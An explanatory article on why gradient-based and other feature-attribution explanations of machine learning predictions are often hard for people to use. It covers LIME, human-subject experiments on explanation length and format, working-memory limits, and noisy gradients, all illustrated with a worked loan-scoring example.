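# Why dense gradients and other explanations that ignore human limits are hard to use

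## What makes an explanation of a prediction interpretable

In machine learning, an explanation of a prediction is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. It can be a sentence, a highlighted picture or a table of numbers. People want one when they have to act on a prediction or live with its consequences, such as a doctor considering a suggested diagnosis or a customer whom a lender has turned down. One of the simplest explanations is the gradient, a list of numbers that can be computed for many modern models using calculus. Even when the list is perfectly accurate, it may not help the reader understand the prediction.

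### A gradient for two features

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Mathematically, it is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns the probability of a class. A feature might be a word count, a pixel value or a patient's age.

Suppose a lender's classifier has two features, yearly income (x₁) and outstanding debt (x₂), both in units of €10,000. It computes a score, z = x₁ − 2x₂, and turns the score into a probability of repayment:

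p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant with an income of €40,000 and debts of €20,000 has x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2, so z = 0 and p = 0.5. The gradient is the list of rates at which p changes when each feature changes slightly. Here, each rate is p(1 − p) times the feature's weight in the score, so the rates are 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 for income and 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5 for debt. An extra €1,000 of income (0.1 of a unit) raises the probability by about 0.025, and an extra €1,000 of debt lowers it by about 0.05. These rates hold only for small changes. If the applicant earned €30,000 more, using the same rates would give an impossible probability of 1.25, while the model's actual output would be about 0.95.

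Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using this list as the explanation. For a model with two classes, where p(x) is the probability of the positive class, they define the explanation vector of an input x₀ as

η(x₀) = ∇p(x), evaluated at x = x₀

The explanation vector has one entry for each feature, and the loan applicant's is (0.25, −0.5). A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature raises the probability of the positive class, and a negative entry means that the increase lowers it. The entry's absolute value gives the strength of the effect. The vector points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest, and moving the input in the opposite direction pushes it towards the other class.

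For models with more than two classes, Baehrens and colleagues reverse the sign by differentiating the probability that the input does *not* belong to the predicted class. A positive entry in the explanation vector then means that increasing the feature makes the predicted class less likely. Readers need to know which sign convention a vector uses to interpret it correctly.

Explaining one input at a time is useful because a feature can matter for one input and not for another. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where one class fills a triangle. A method that ranks features over the whole dataset correctly finds that both coordinates are equally important. The gradients at individual points show that along two of the triangle's edges the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate, while on the hypotenuse and at the corners both contribute.

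A gradient is one kind of feature attribution, an explanation that scores each feature for its part in one prediction. Researchers have proposed hundreds of attribution methods, yet *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), a paper on how to test explanations with users, notes that it remains unclear what a high score means. In the loan example, debt matters twice as much as income according to the gradient. But the applicant's income adds 4 to the score and the debt subtracts 4, so a method that scores each feature by its share of the total would rate them equal and opposite. Both are correct, since the gradient measures how the score would change if the features changed a little, while the shares measure how much each feature contributed to the present score. Someone who sees only two numbers labeled "importance" cannot tell which of these they measure.

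### The requirement in the LIME paper

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a short linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input. The paper requires any explanation to be interpretable, meaning that it gives a "qualitative understanding" of how the input variables relate to the model's response. In its example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists a few of the patient's symptoms, with sneezing and headache counting towards flu and the absence of fatigue counting against it. Without doing any arithmetic, a doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu and decide whether the prediction is based on sensible evidence.

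Ribeiro and colleagues add that interpretability must take the user's limitations into account, so no mathematical form is interpretable in itself. They write that a linear model or a gradient vector "may or may not be interpretable". If hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. The explanation may also need different input variables from the model's, because people may not understand the features the model uses.

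Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reached a similar view by considering the model itself. He suggests that, in the strictest sense, a person understands a model if they can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but the limits of human cognition restrict how much people can disagree about it. By this standard, a linear model with very many features or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, although people commonly call linear models interpretable and neural networks opaque.

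Against gradients in particular, Ribeiro and colleagues raise three objections.

- An explanation by gradient can contain thousands of non-zero weights, because nothing in the method limits its length to what a person can handle.
- When the model is confident the gradient is close to zero, which makes its coefficients difficult to interpret.
- The model's original features may be nonsensical to humans, as with word embeddings, the lists of typically hundreds of learned numbers that stand for words inside a model.

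These objections are brief arguments from the paper's comparison of LIME with earlier work. The paper's experiments with human subjects never included a gradient, so they don't measure how badly people would have done with one. None of the three objections applies to the loan applicant's vector, because it has only two entries, neither is close to zero, and both refer to things that a borrower recognises.

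### Accurate and readable are different properties

The second requirement in the LIME paper is local fidelity, which means that an explanation must match the model's behaviour on inputs near the one whose prediction it explains. An explanation usually can't match the model everywhere, since only a full description of the model would do that. But if it doesn't match the model even near the input, it doesn't explain the model's prediction.

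An explanation can have fidelity without interpretability, or the reverse. If the lender's classifier had 10,000 features instead of two, the lender could answer a refused applicant by printing all the weights and the formula that combines them. The printout would be faithful, because anyone with enough time could use it to reproduce the model's output for any applicant, but it would be unreadable. If a clerk instead said, "You moved house too recently", the applicant would understand at once. But if the model had no feature for changes of address, the explanation would be false, because a different moving date would leave the probability unchanged.

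An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step in the process meets that standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59 of the judgment, cited in Mondaq's legal commentary *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*).

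Lipton offers a human parallel to the clerk's sentence. Journalists and social scientists have found that explaining admissions decisions by virtues such as leadership or originality often disguises racial or gender discrimination. He warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy their audience may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. Accordingly, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, ask researchers to state which criterion they are using to judge an explanation and to evaluate faithfulness separately.

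The gradient is fairly faithful to the model. When a model outputs a smooth probability, the gradient follows it precisely by definition, as Baehrens and colleagues point out. Classifiers that output only a label have no slope to measure, so for these they take the gradient of a stand-in, a smooth model (a Parzen window classifier) that imitates the original's labels. In their test on handwritten digits, the stand-in disagreed with the original on only 2% of the test images, but two models can agree on nearly every label and still have different slopes. Ribeiro and colleagues criticise gradient explanations for poor local fidelity, but they tested this stand-in version, so their criticism does not apply to a gradient taken directly from the model.

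### Interpretable to whom

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms "to a human", so whether an explanation is interpretable depends largely on who reads it. Ribeiro and colleagues suppose that machine learning practitioners might be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them), while laypeople would be more comfortable with a few weighted features. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the time available matters, since someone deciding at a patient's bedside must understand the explanation quickly, whereas a scientist may have hours to spend on it. They also expect that specialists may prefer a somewhat larger and more sophisticated explanation that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque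 one.

Specialists can sometimes make sense of long gradients. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations in DNA from counts of 142 molecular substructures, then computed a gradient for each of 4,512 test compounds. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient, nine of the ten known to cause mutations came near the top, and the five known to counteract them had an average rank of 138 out of 142. The gradients also reflected an exception known to toxicologists: epoxides tend to make compounds mutagenic, but not in steroids. The comparison with known chemistry was possible because every feature had a chemical meaning. But the researchers knew what to look for and read averages and distributions over thousands of compounds. They did not test whether anyone could make sense of a single vector of 142 numbers for an unfamiliar compound,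 which is harder.

### Testing whether an explanation helps

If interpretability depends on people, researchers can measure it by giving people tasks. One of the tasks Doshi-Velez and Kim propose is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Researchers compare the results with those of people who had no explanation. In the loan example, a person who has seen the first applicant's probability of 0.5 and the vector (0.25, −0.5) might be asked to predict the output for someone with the same debts and an income of €50,000. Adding 0.25 to 0.5 gives a prediction of 0.75, which is close to the model's output of 0.73.

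The printout and the clerk's sentence would both fail such a test. A reader could not finish the calculation in the printout, and someone who believed the clerk's sentence would wrongly expect the moving date to affect the outcome. This is why *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) recommends simulation tasks as rigorous tests of faithfulness that also capture many aspects of intelligibility.

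The test needs careful design, because many explanations reveal the model's output. A LIME explanation, for instance, includes the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this problem by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. Their participants, 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. Hase and Bansal also chose test items so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, because otherwise participants could have scored well by simply giving the true answer. In another test, participants saw the model's output for an input and predicted what the output would be after the input was changed.

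With both tests combined, only one of the five explanation methods produced a clear gain, and only on one kind of data. LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%, on tables of personal records used to predict income. On film reviews, its gain was about one point, well within the margin of error. No method had a clear effect in forward simulation alone. The study was small, with wide error margins, so it could have missed modest benefits. It also didn't test plain gradients.

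Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that explanations with higher ratings helped people predict the system's output better. An explanation that combined four methods was among the best rated, but it improved participants' accuracy on the tabular data by only a third of a percentage point. Asking people whether they feel they understand a system is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict its output.

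Language models can now easily write fluent explanations, and in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) examined whether fluency helps. They gave a language model an explanation of how a small question-answering model had answered one question about a passage, then had it predict the small model's answer to a second question. Across three small models, naming the single most influential word changed the predictor's exact-match accuracy by −1.1 to +0.6 points. Quoting the most influential sentence in a stiff, fixed template added 10 to 17 points. When another language model reworded the attributed evidence into smoother prose, the gain was only about 2 points.

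The largest gains, of 18 to 24 points, came from the step-by-step reasoning the models wrote before answering. Reasoning written by Llama-3-8B, one of the three models, improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18, presumably because it helped the predictor solve the task. A good simulation score can therefore overstate how much an explanation reveals about the model that produced it. Hong and Roth leave open how closely a language model's success at these predictions matches a human reader's.

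## How much of an explanation a person can take in

If a gradient with thousands of entries is too long to be useful, people who design explanations need to know how many entries a person can use. Psychologists have studied a related question since the 1950s, and some writers on machine learning borrow their figures.

### Working memory and chunks

Working memory is the small store in which people keep information while they use it, such as a phone number between hearing and dialling it. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller argued that working memory holds about seven items. What counts as one item depends on what a person already knows. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of CIAFBINSA, which is hard to remember as nine separate letters. Someone who recognises the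 names of the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA has only three things to remember. Each name is a cognitive chunk, a group of items that a person remembers as a single unit.

According to *The Keyhole Effect* (Reddy, 2026), the psychologist Nelson Cowan lowered Miller's figure in 2001 to about four chunks when people can't rehearse the items or get help from long-term memory. But a single chunk can contain a lot. Reddy notes that a chess master looking at a board sees familiar configurations instead of 32 separate pieces.

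Both figures describe how much people can hold in mind. They don't limit the length of a printed explanation, because a reader who forgets an entry can look at it again.

Reddy, who writes about the difficulty of analysing data through a chatbot, expresses this distinction in a formula for mental overload:

O = max(0, m − v − W)

Here, m is the number of items a person needs in order to reason correctly, v is the number of those that stay visible, and W is the capacity of working memory, about four. If a task needs eight items and the chat window shows one, the overload is 8 − 1 − 4 = 3. If the screen shows four of the eight, the other four fit in memory and the overload is zero. Reddy offers the formula as a first approximation and has not tested it. The formula gives an overload of zero for any explanation that fits on one screen, whether the list has ten entries or a hundred, because every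 item is visible.

Even when readers don't have to memorize the entries, a list of a hundred is harder to use than a list of ten, because they have to find the entries that matter and work out what they imply together. In the loan example, checking an applicant's score means multiplying each feature by its weight and keeping a running total. This takes two multiplications and one addition when there are two features. With a hundred features, the reader still has only one total to remember, but the work takes far longer and the reader is much more likely to make a mistake.

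In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue that someone who reads a table row with 500 columns, one variable at a time, rapidly exceeds Miller's limit of seven plus or minus two. But the reader would exceed that limit only if they had to keep all the values in mind at once. Karolczak and Stefanowski propose explanations that group a few interacting features into one recognisable pattern, which the reader can handle as a single chunk. This should help most when the reader already knows the pattern. For example, the letters CIA work as a chunk for people who have heard of the agency, but anyone else would first have to learn the name.

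### What an extra line or concept costs

Lage and colleagues measured how much different kinds of length slow readers down. They used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules that the reader searches for the one that fits the case. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't answer from prior knowledge, and each question concerned a different alien. The researchers made the rules resemble the output of a machine learning system but wrote them by hand, which let them change one property at a time.

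Participants performed three tasks. In simulation, they used the rules to choose a food or medicine for the alien. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules. In the counterfactual task, the researchers changed one fact about the alien, and participants decided whether this affected the recommendation.

The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 150 to each of six experiments. They analysed the answers of 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions, and six had spent more than five minutes on a single question. Excluding them removed people who rushed through for the money, but probably also some who found the rules too hard, so the results describe readers who could already cope with the task.

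Counting only correct answers, Lage and colleagues estimated these increases in response time:

| Change to the explanation | Extra seconds (recipes) | Extra seconds (medicine) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts separately | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

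Adding concepts and naming them had statistically significant effects in both settings, but repetition had no significant effect in either. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, extra lines and terms had a significant effect in only one setting. According to the paper's text, that setting was recipes, but the p-values in its table indicate that it was medicine.

A concept in these experiments is a combination of conditions that can recur in several rules. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by the same group, gives the example of an alien that counts as "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing. An explanation can define "windy" on its own line and then use the word in its rules, or it can repeat "checking the news or coughing" each time. Defining the word slowed people down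 by 8 to 13 seconds, although Lage and colleagues had expected it to make them faster by breaking a long rule into simpler pieces.

Lage and colleagues suggest that when a concept has a name, the reader must consult two lines, one that defines the concept and one that uses it. The definitions also made the explanation longer because they were added to its four rules. A third possibility is that the names were unfamiliar. A reader has to find the definition of "windy" to know what it means for a coughing alien, whereas a doctor doesn't need to look up "fever". Lage and colleagues leave open whether familiar concepts would change the result, so the experiment doesn't rule out the kind of grouping that Karolczak and Stefanowski propose.

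The study's design also partly explains the gap between six seconds for a concept and one second for a line. Participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer, but they could skip a line as soon as they saw that its conditions didn't fit. People can read a feature attribution in either way. A doctor who wants to know whether a headache contributed to a prediction of flu can skip to that entry, while someone who wants to reconstruct the model's score has to use every entry.

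None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they believe participants therefore took longer when an explanation was harder to use, rather than making more mistakes. In their pilot studies, time limits led to much lower accuracy. A longer explanation might therefore cause more mistakes at a patient's bedside than in an office, although the main experiments did not test this.

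The type of question affected response time at least as much as the length of the explanation did. In the experiment on length, a counterfactual question took 14 to 21 seconds longer than a simulation question, while the estimates imply that lengthening an explanation from two lines to ten added about 8 or 9 seconds. Participants also rated longer explanations as harder to use. Lage and colleagues treat these ratings with caution, because people who are paid per task earn less per hour when each question takes longer.

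Narayanan and colleagues, who used only the verification task, also found that extra lines and new concepts slowed people down much more than repeated conditions did. Largely the same researchers ran both studies, using the same alien world and never showing anyone more than ten rules. The results don't show how long a person would need for a gradient with thousands of entries, or whether anyone would finish reading it.

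### Two coefficients or eight

Following an explanation quickly is useful only if it leads to better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in the United States, that tested people's understanding of a model together with their decisions.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side using a linear model. They all saw the same eight features of each apartment, including its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Some participants had a model that used only floor area and number of bathrooms, and others had one that used all eight features. Only half of each group saw the model's coefficients. The two models were almost equally accurate, and for ordinary apartments the researchers chose examples on which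 the models' rounded predictions agreed. Any difference between the groups' answers therefore came from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they first guessed what the model would predict (a forward simulation test). They then saw the model's actual prediction and estimated the price themselves. Another group estimated the prices without a model.

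People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model made the smallest errors in guessing its predictions. They only had to add $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then adjust the total by a constant. People who saw all eight coefficients made the largest errors, larger on average than those of people who saw none. They also made the largest errors in estimating the real prices of ordinary apartments.

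The researchers had not planned these comparisons for the eight-coefficient group, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels. The number of coefficients may not fully explain the pattern. The eight-feature model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to correct for its overlap with the number of bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the negative weight may have confused people or looked like a mistake.

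Understanding the two-feature model did not make people use it better. On ordinary apartments, the model's predictions were more accurate than the participants' estimates, so most people would have done better by copying the model. But those who saw its two coefficients followed it no more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this, and the difference was not significant in the second.

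The researchers also tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. They invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone and predicted far too high a price, because it didn't consider how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment could reasonably have. Anyone who saw the model's coefficients could have spotted the problem, and the researchers had used them to design the example. Yet in both experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected the price less than people who didn't.

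For a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment, people with a model made worse estimates than people without one, and those who could see the model's coefficients did even worse.

In a third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before they were introduced to a model, then revised their estimates. Seeing the model's coefficients made no significant difference to how well they corrected the errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. One was information overload, where the displayed numbers keep people from noticing the odd layout. The other was anchoring, the tendency to make estimates closer to a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's prediction when they estimated the price, and those who understood the model well had guessed a high number. In the third, they saw their own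 earlier price estimate instead.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the first explanation. The researchers stopped asking participants to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. They also showed some participants a red message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model less than those who didn't, as before. With the message, the difference essentially disappeared.

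The result fits an attention-based explanation, but "information overload" suggests a large amount of information, and this experiment used only the two-feature model. If two coefficients can distract people from a strange floor plan, shortening the list from eight to two won't prevent the problem. The earlier experiments had also shown no strong effect of the number of features on whether people corrected the errors. The message doesn't establish why people had overlooked the layout. They may have been busy with the numbers or trusted a formula they could check.

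Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that decision aids should warn users about unusual cases, prompt them for their own estimates first and show the coefficients only on request. They caution that their experiments covered only laypeople, one task and one kind of model. They also expect transparent models to remain useful for other purposes, such as checking that a model used in court doesn't rely on race.

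### How people read a list of scores

These experiments recorded people's answers but not how they reached them. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while they predicted a classifier's output from five attributes, such as a wine's alcohol content and pH. In some trials the students had no explanation, and in others they saw either importance scores, which showed only the evidence for the prediction, or signed attributions, whose bars showed evidence for or against it.

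Even with only five attributes, the students did not use them all. Without an explanation, they tried to learn which attributes mattered and ignored the rest. With signed bars, every student settled on adding up the evidence on each side. They often looked only at the longest bars and turned to the shorter ones when the two sides were nearly equal. One student just counted the bars of each colour.

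Students reasoned less consistently with importance scores. Some remembered earlier cases with similar values for the most important attributes. Others guessed which way each bar pointed and added the bars up. A few looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the attributes' values, which is unreliable because an attribute's importance depends on its value. Some became confused and stopped using the explanation.

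Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested 335 people online, after excluding 165 who had failed a comprehension check. People who saw signed bars generally predicted the model's output better than people who had no explanation, and marginally better than people who saw importance scores. This looks more encouraging than Hase and Bansal's results, but these participants saw an explanation of the same prediction they were trying to guess, so they could have added up its bars to get the answer without any wider understanding of the model. People who had practised with explanations still did better than the others after the researchers took the explanations away, which is a stronger sign of learning.

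The researchers wrote a computer model of each strategy the online participants might have used and checked which one best matched each person's answers. About 14% of participants best matched random guessing. Among the rest, everyone who saw signed bars matched the adding strategy. Of those who saw importance scores, 22% to 35%, depending on the dataset, matched a strategy that ignores the explanation. The models also included a setting for how many features a person attends to, and changing it had no consistent effect on accuracy.

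The researchers next used these models as virtual users to test longer lists, raising the number of attributes from one to nine. Without an explanation, the virtual users became less accurate as the list grew, but with signed attributions they became more accurate. Bin Rawshan and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for later studies to test on people. One reason for caution is that a virtual user adds up all the signed bars, while the students often looked only at the longest. The simulation therefore can't show what happens when a person loses track or gives up halfway down the list.

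The virtual users also did worse with scores from the plain gradient than with scores from LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients. The last two methods divide a model's output among its features. This result, too, is only a hypothesis, since the human participants saw only explanations from LIME or SHAP. Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the gradient lacks completeness, which means its scores need not add up to the change in output they are meant to explain.

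All the students read signed bars by adding them up, and the loan example shows how this could mislead them. The gradient is always p(1 − p) for income and −2p(1 − p) for debt, so its entries add up to a negative number for every applicant. A reader who added them would expect a refusal even for someone with a high income and no debts who, according to the model, is almost certain to repay.

### Longer explanations, workload and confidence

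More recent studies have varied how much an explanation contains, though usually along with its format. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small screens. People took longer to choose a recommendation with unstructured text than with no explanation, and a structured version designed to be read at a glance added less than half as much time. How well participants felt they understood the AI did not differ significantly.

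*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) compared increasingly detailed explanations in a system for breast cancer care. Concise, visually clear explanations showed the most promise for reducing mental effort, while a condition with more complex and detailed information increased it. The longer explanation was also more complex, so this result doesn't show the effect of length alone.

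Short explanations also have drawbacks. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, which found that people needed complete explanations to build an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. They also cite work by Bussone and colleagues on clinical software, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short or missing explanations prevented this overreliance but reduced trust.

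The form of an explanation can matter even when length is not the main difference. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared several kinds of explanation for loan decisions. Participants reported understanding counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to change to alter the outcome, less well than feature-based ones.

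None of this research supports a fixed limit of four, seven or any other number of features. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared only two features with eight, so they could not have found a turning point in between. Lage and colleagues used a straight-line estimate, which assumes that each extra line has the same effect and so can't reveal a length at which understanding suddenly collapses. The students in the *CoAX* study varied how many bars they read from case to case, depending on how close the evidence was. A designer who wants to set a limit would have to test it with the intended readers on the task they need to perform.

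Such a test would need to measure more than confidence, because confidence can rise without a matching gain in accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how the language model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but the share of correct predictions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

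*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) found a similar gap when people received more layers of information. Participants were right 36% of the time without any added layers, 42% with two layers of structured information, and 39% with those two layers plus a narrative written by a language model. None of these differences was statistically significant. Average confidence rose from 3.33 without the added layers to 3.81 with the structured information and 3.92 with the narrative as well, although the last increase was not significant. Average confidence in wrong answers also rose, from 3.46 without the added layers to 3.90 with all of them.

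## Why a gradient with thousands of entries is hard to read

The experiments on length used explanations of at most ten rules or eight coefficients. The gradient of an ordinary image classifier has more than 150,000 entries, one for every number in the image.

### One entry for every input

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by learned weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. Many image classifiers use a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so a unit with a negative total is off.

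To compute the gradient, a program first runs the network forwards and records which units are on. It then works backwards from the score of one class. A unit just before the score affects it at a rate equal to the weight that connects them. An earlier unit affects the score through every later unit it feeds, so the program multiplies the weights along each route and adds the products, skipping routes through any unit that is off. At the input, this gives one rate for each input number. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explained a prediction by a network with 1,000 classes using a single backward pass.

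A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so its gradient has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries. Reading one entry per second would take almost 42 hours.

Few of these entries are exactly zero, because nothing in the calculation removes small effects. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula for a very simple network, which slides a filter of nine weights over a grey image, applies ReLU at each position and adds up the results. For a pixel in row i and column j, away from the border, the entry is

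∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ, with k and m each running from −1 to 1

Here, l is the network's output, w stands for the filter's weights, and a is 1 where a unit is on and 0 where it is off. Each pixel falls under nine positions of the filter, so its gradient entry is the sum of up to nine weights. The entry is exactly zero only if all nine units are off or the weights for the units that are on cancel out. In a deep network, a pixel usually affects the output through far more than nine paths, so an exact zero is even less likely. The entries can all become tiny when the model is confident, but there are still just as many to read.

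### Showing only the top ten

An obvious remedy is to sort the entries by absolute value and show the ten largest. How much this leaves out depends on how quickly the absolute values fall.

Suppose a gradient has 10,000 entries, with sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The ten largest add up to 2.93 and all 10,000 add up to 9.79, so the top ten make up about 30% of the total. If all the entries were the same size, any ten would make up 0.1%.

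| Entries shown | Share of the total if sizes fall as 1/rank | Share if all sizes are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 53% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 10% |

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observed in *SmoothGrad* that a few pixels in an image have much larger gradients than the average. But even the top 1% of pixels in a 224 by 224 image is about 500 pixels, far more than a person would read as a list.

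The omitted entries can also reverse the reader's conclusion. In the 1/rank example, suppose the ten displayed entries are positive and the rest are negative. If every feature rises by 0.01, a reader of the short list will expect the output to rise by about 0.029. But the omitted entries lower the output by about 0.069, so it falls by about 0.039 overall.

This is an extreme case, but the direction reverses whenever more than about 71% of the omitted weight is negative. If the signs are random, the omitted entries mostly cancel out, leaving a total of around 0.3 in either direction, and the top ten still give the right direction. The short list is most likely to mislead when many small effects point the same way, as they might when brighter lighting changes every pixel in a photograph. LIME fits a new, short model instead of just deleting entries, so it can adjust the weights of the features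 it keeps.

### The unit of measurement

Sorting by size also assumes that the sizes are comparable. In the loan example, income and debt were both in units of €10,000, and the gradient was 0.25 for income and −0.5 for debt. If the lender records income in units of €100,000 instead, one unit of income is ten times as much money, so the income entry becomes 2.5. Income now appears to matter five times as much as debt, even though the model gives every applicant the same probability as before.

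A common solution is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of its spread in the data. Baehrens and colleagues rescaled their chemical compound data this way, and did the same for a classifier of iris flowers, using the mean and variance of the training set. Each entry then gives the effect of a change measured in standard deviations. This puts a petal's length and width on a common scale, but the result depends on the training examples. For example, a standard deviation of income is a much smaller sum among students than among bankers.

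Another solution is to multiply each entry by the feature's value. For the first applicant, this gives 4 × 0.25 = 1 for income and 2 × (−0.5) = −1 for debt. With income in units of €100,000, the product for income is still 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. Smilkov and colleagues note that such products make sense as contributions to a score in a linear model. However, the product is zero for any feature whose value is zero. If a program encodes black as 0, the explanation of a correctly recognised black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

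Images don't have the problem of units, since every pixel uses the same scale. But two almost identical images can have very different gradients, a problem that is more visible in images.

### Noisy gradients

A function can be almost straight and still have a slope that changes wildly. For example, take

f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, so on a graph it looks like a straight line with a slope of 1. But its actual slope is 1 + cos(1000x), which is 2 at x = 0 and falls to 0 by x = 0.00314. Both slopes are correct, but neither describes how the function behaves over any distance a reader would care about.

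Smilkov and colleagues looked for this effect in an image classifier. They added imperceptible random noise to a photograph and moved from the original to the altered copy in small steps. The network classified every image correctly, yet the gradient entries for a single pixel's red, green and blue values, measured relative to the gradient's largest entry, changed sharply.

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image:

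M̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ M(x + gᵢ), with i running from 1 to n

M(x) is the gradient of the class score at image x, n is the number of copies, and each gᵢ is noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For the wavy line, with σ = 0.01 and 50 copies, the formula gives a slope of about 1, give or take 0.1. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

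They looked at 200 images and judged the results consistently more coherent than plain gradients. This was a judgement about appearance, because they had no correct answer to compare the results with. They acknowledged that the original noise might be accurate, since scattered pixels could be central to the network's decision, and called their own account a conjecture.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, describe a mechanism that could produce such noise. A route through a ReLU network contributes to the gradient only if every unit on it is active. They assume that in each layer, half the units are active for any given input and a quarter are active for both of any two inputs. After L layers, 1/2ᴸ of the routes contribute for one input and 1/4ᴸ for both, so only 1/2ᴸ of the routes that contribute for the first input also contribute for the second.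 The correlation between the two gradients falls at the same rate, to about 0.001 with ten layers.

Balduzzi and colleagues built networks that take a single number as input and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced points. With one hidden layer, the slopes changed gradually from point to point. With 24 layers, they looked like random noise. In residual networks, which include connections that skip layers, the correlation between slopes at nearby points falls much more slowly with depth. It falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, when the network also rescales its layers suitably.

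This theory describes untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. They studied why deep networks are hard to train, not explanations. Their calculation also applies to typical pairs of inputs, whereas two nearly identical photographs should switch on mostly the same units. The theory therefore makes noisy gradients plausible but doesn't show that shattering causes the noise in any particular explanation.

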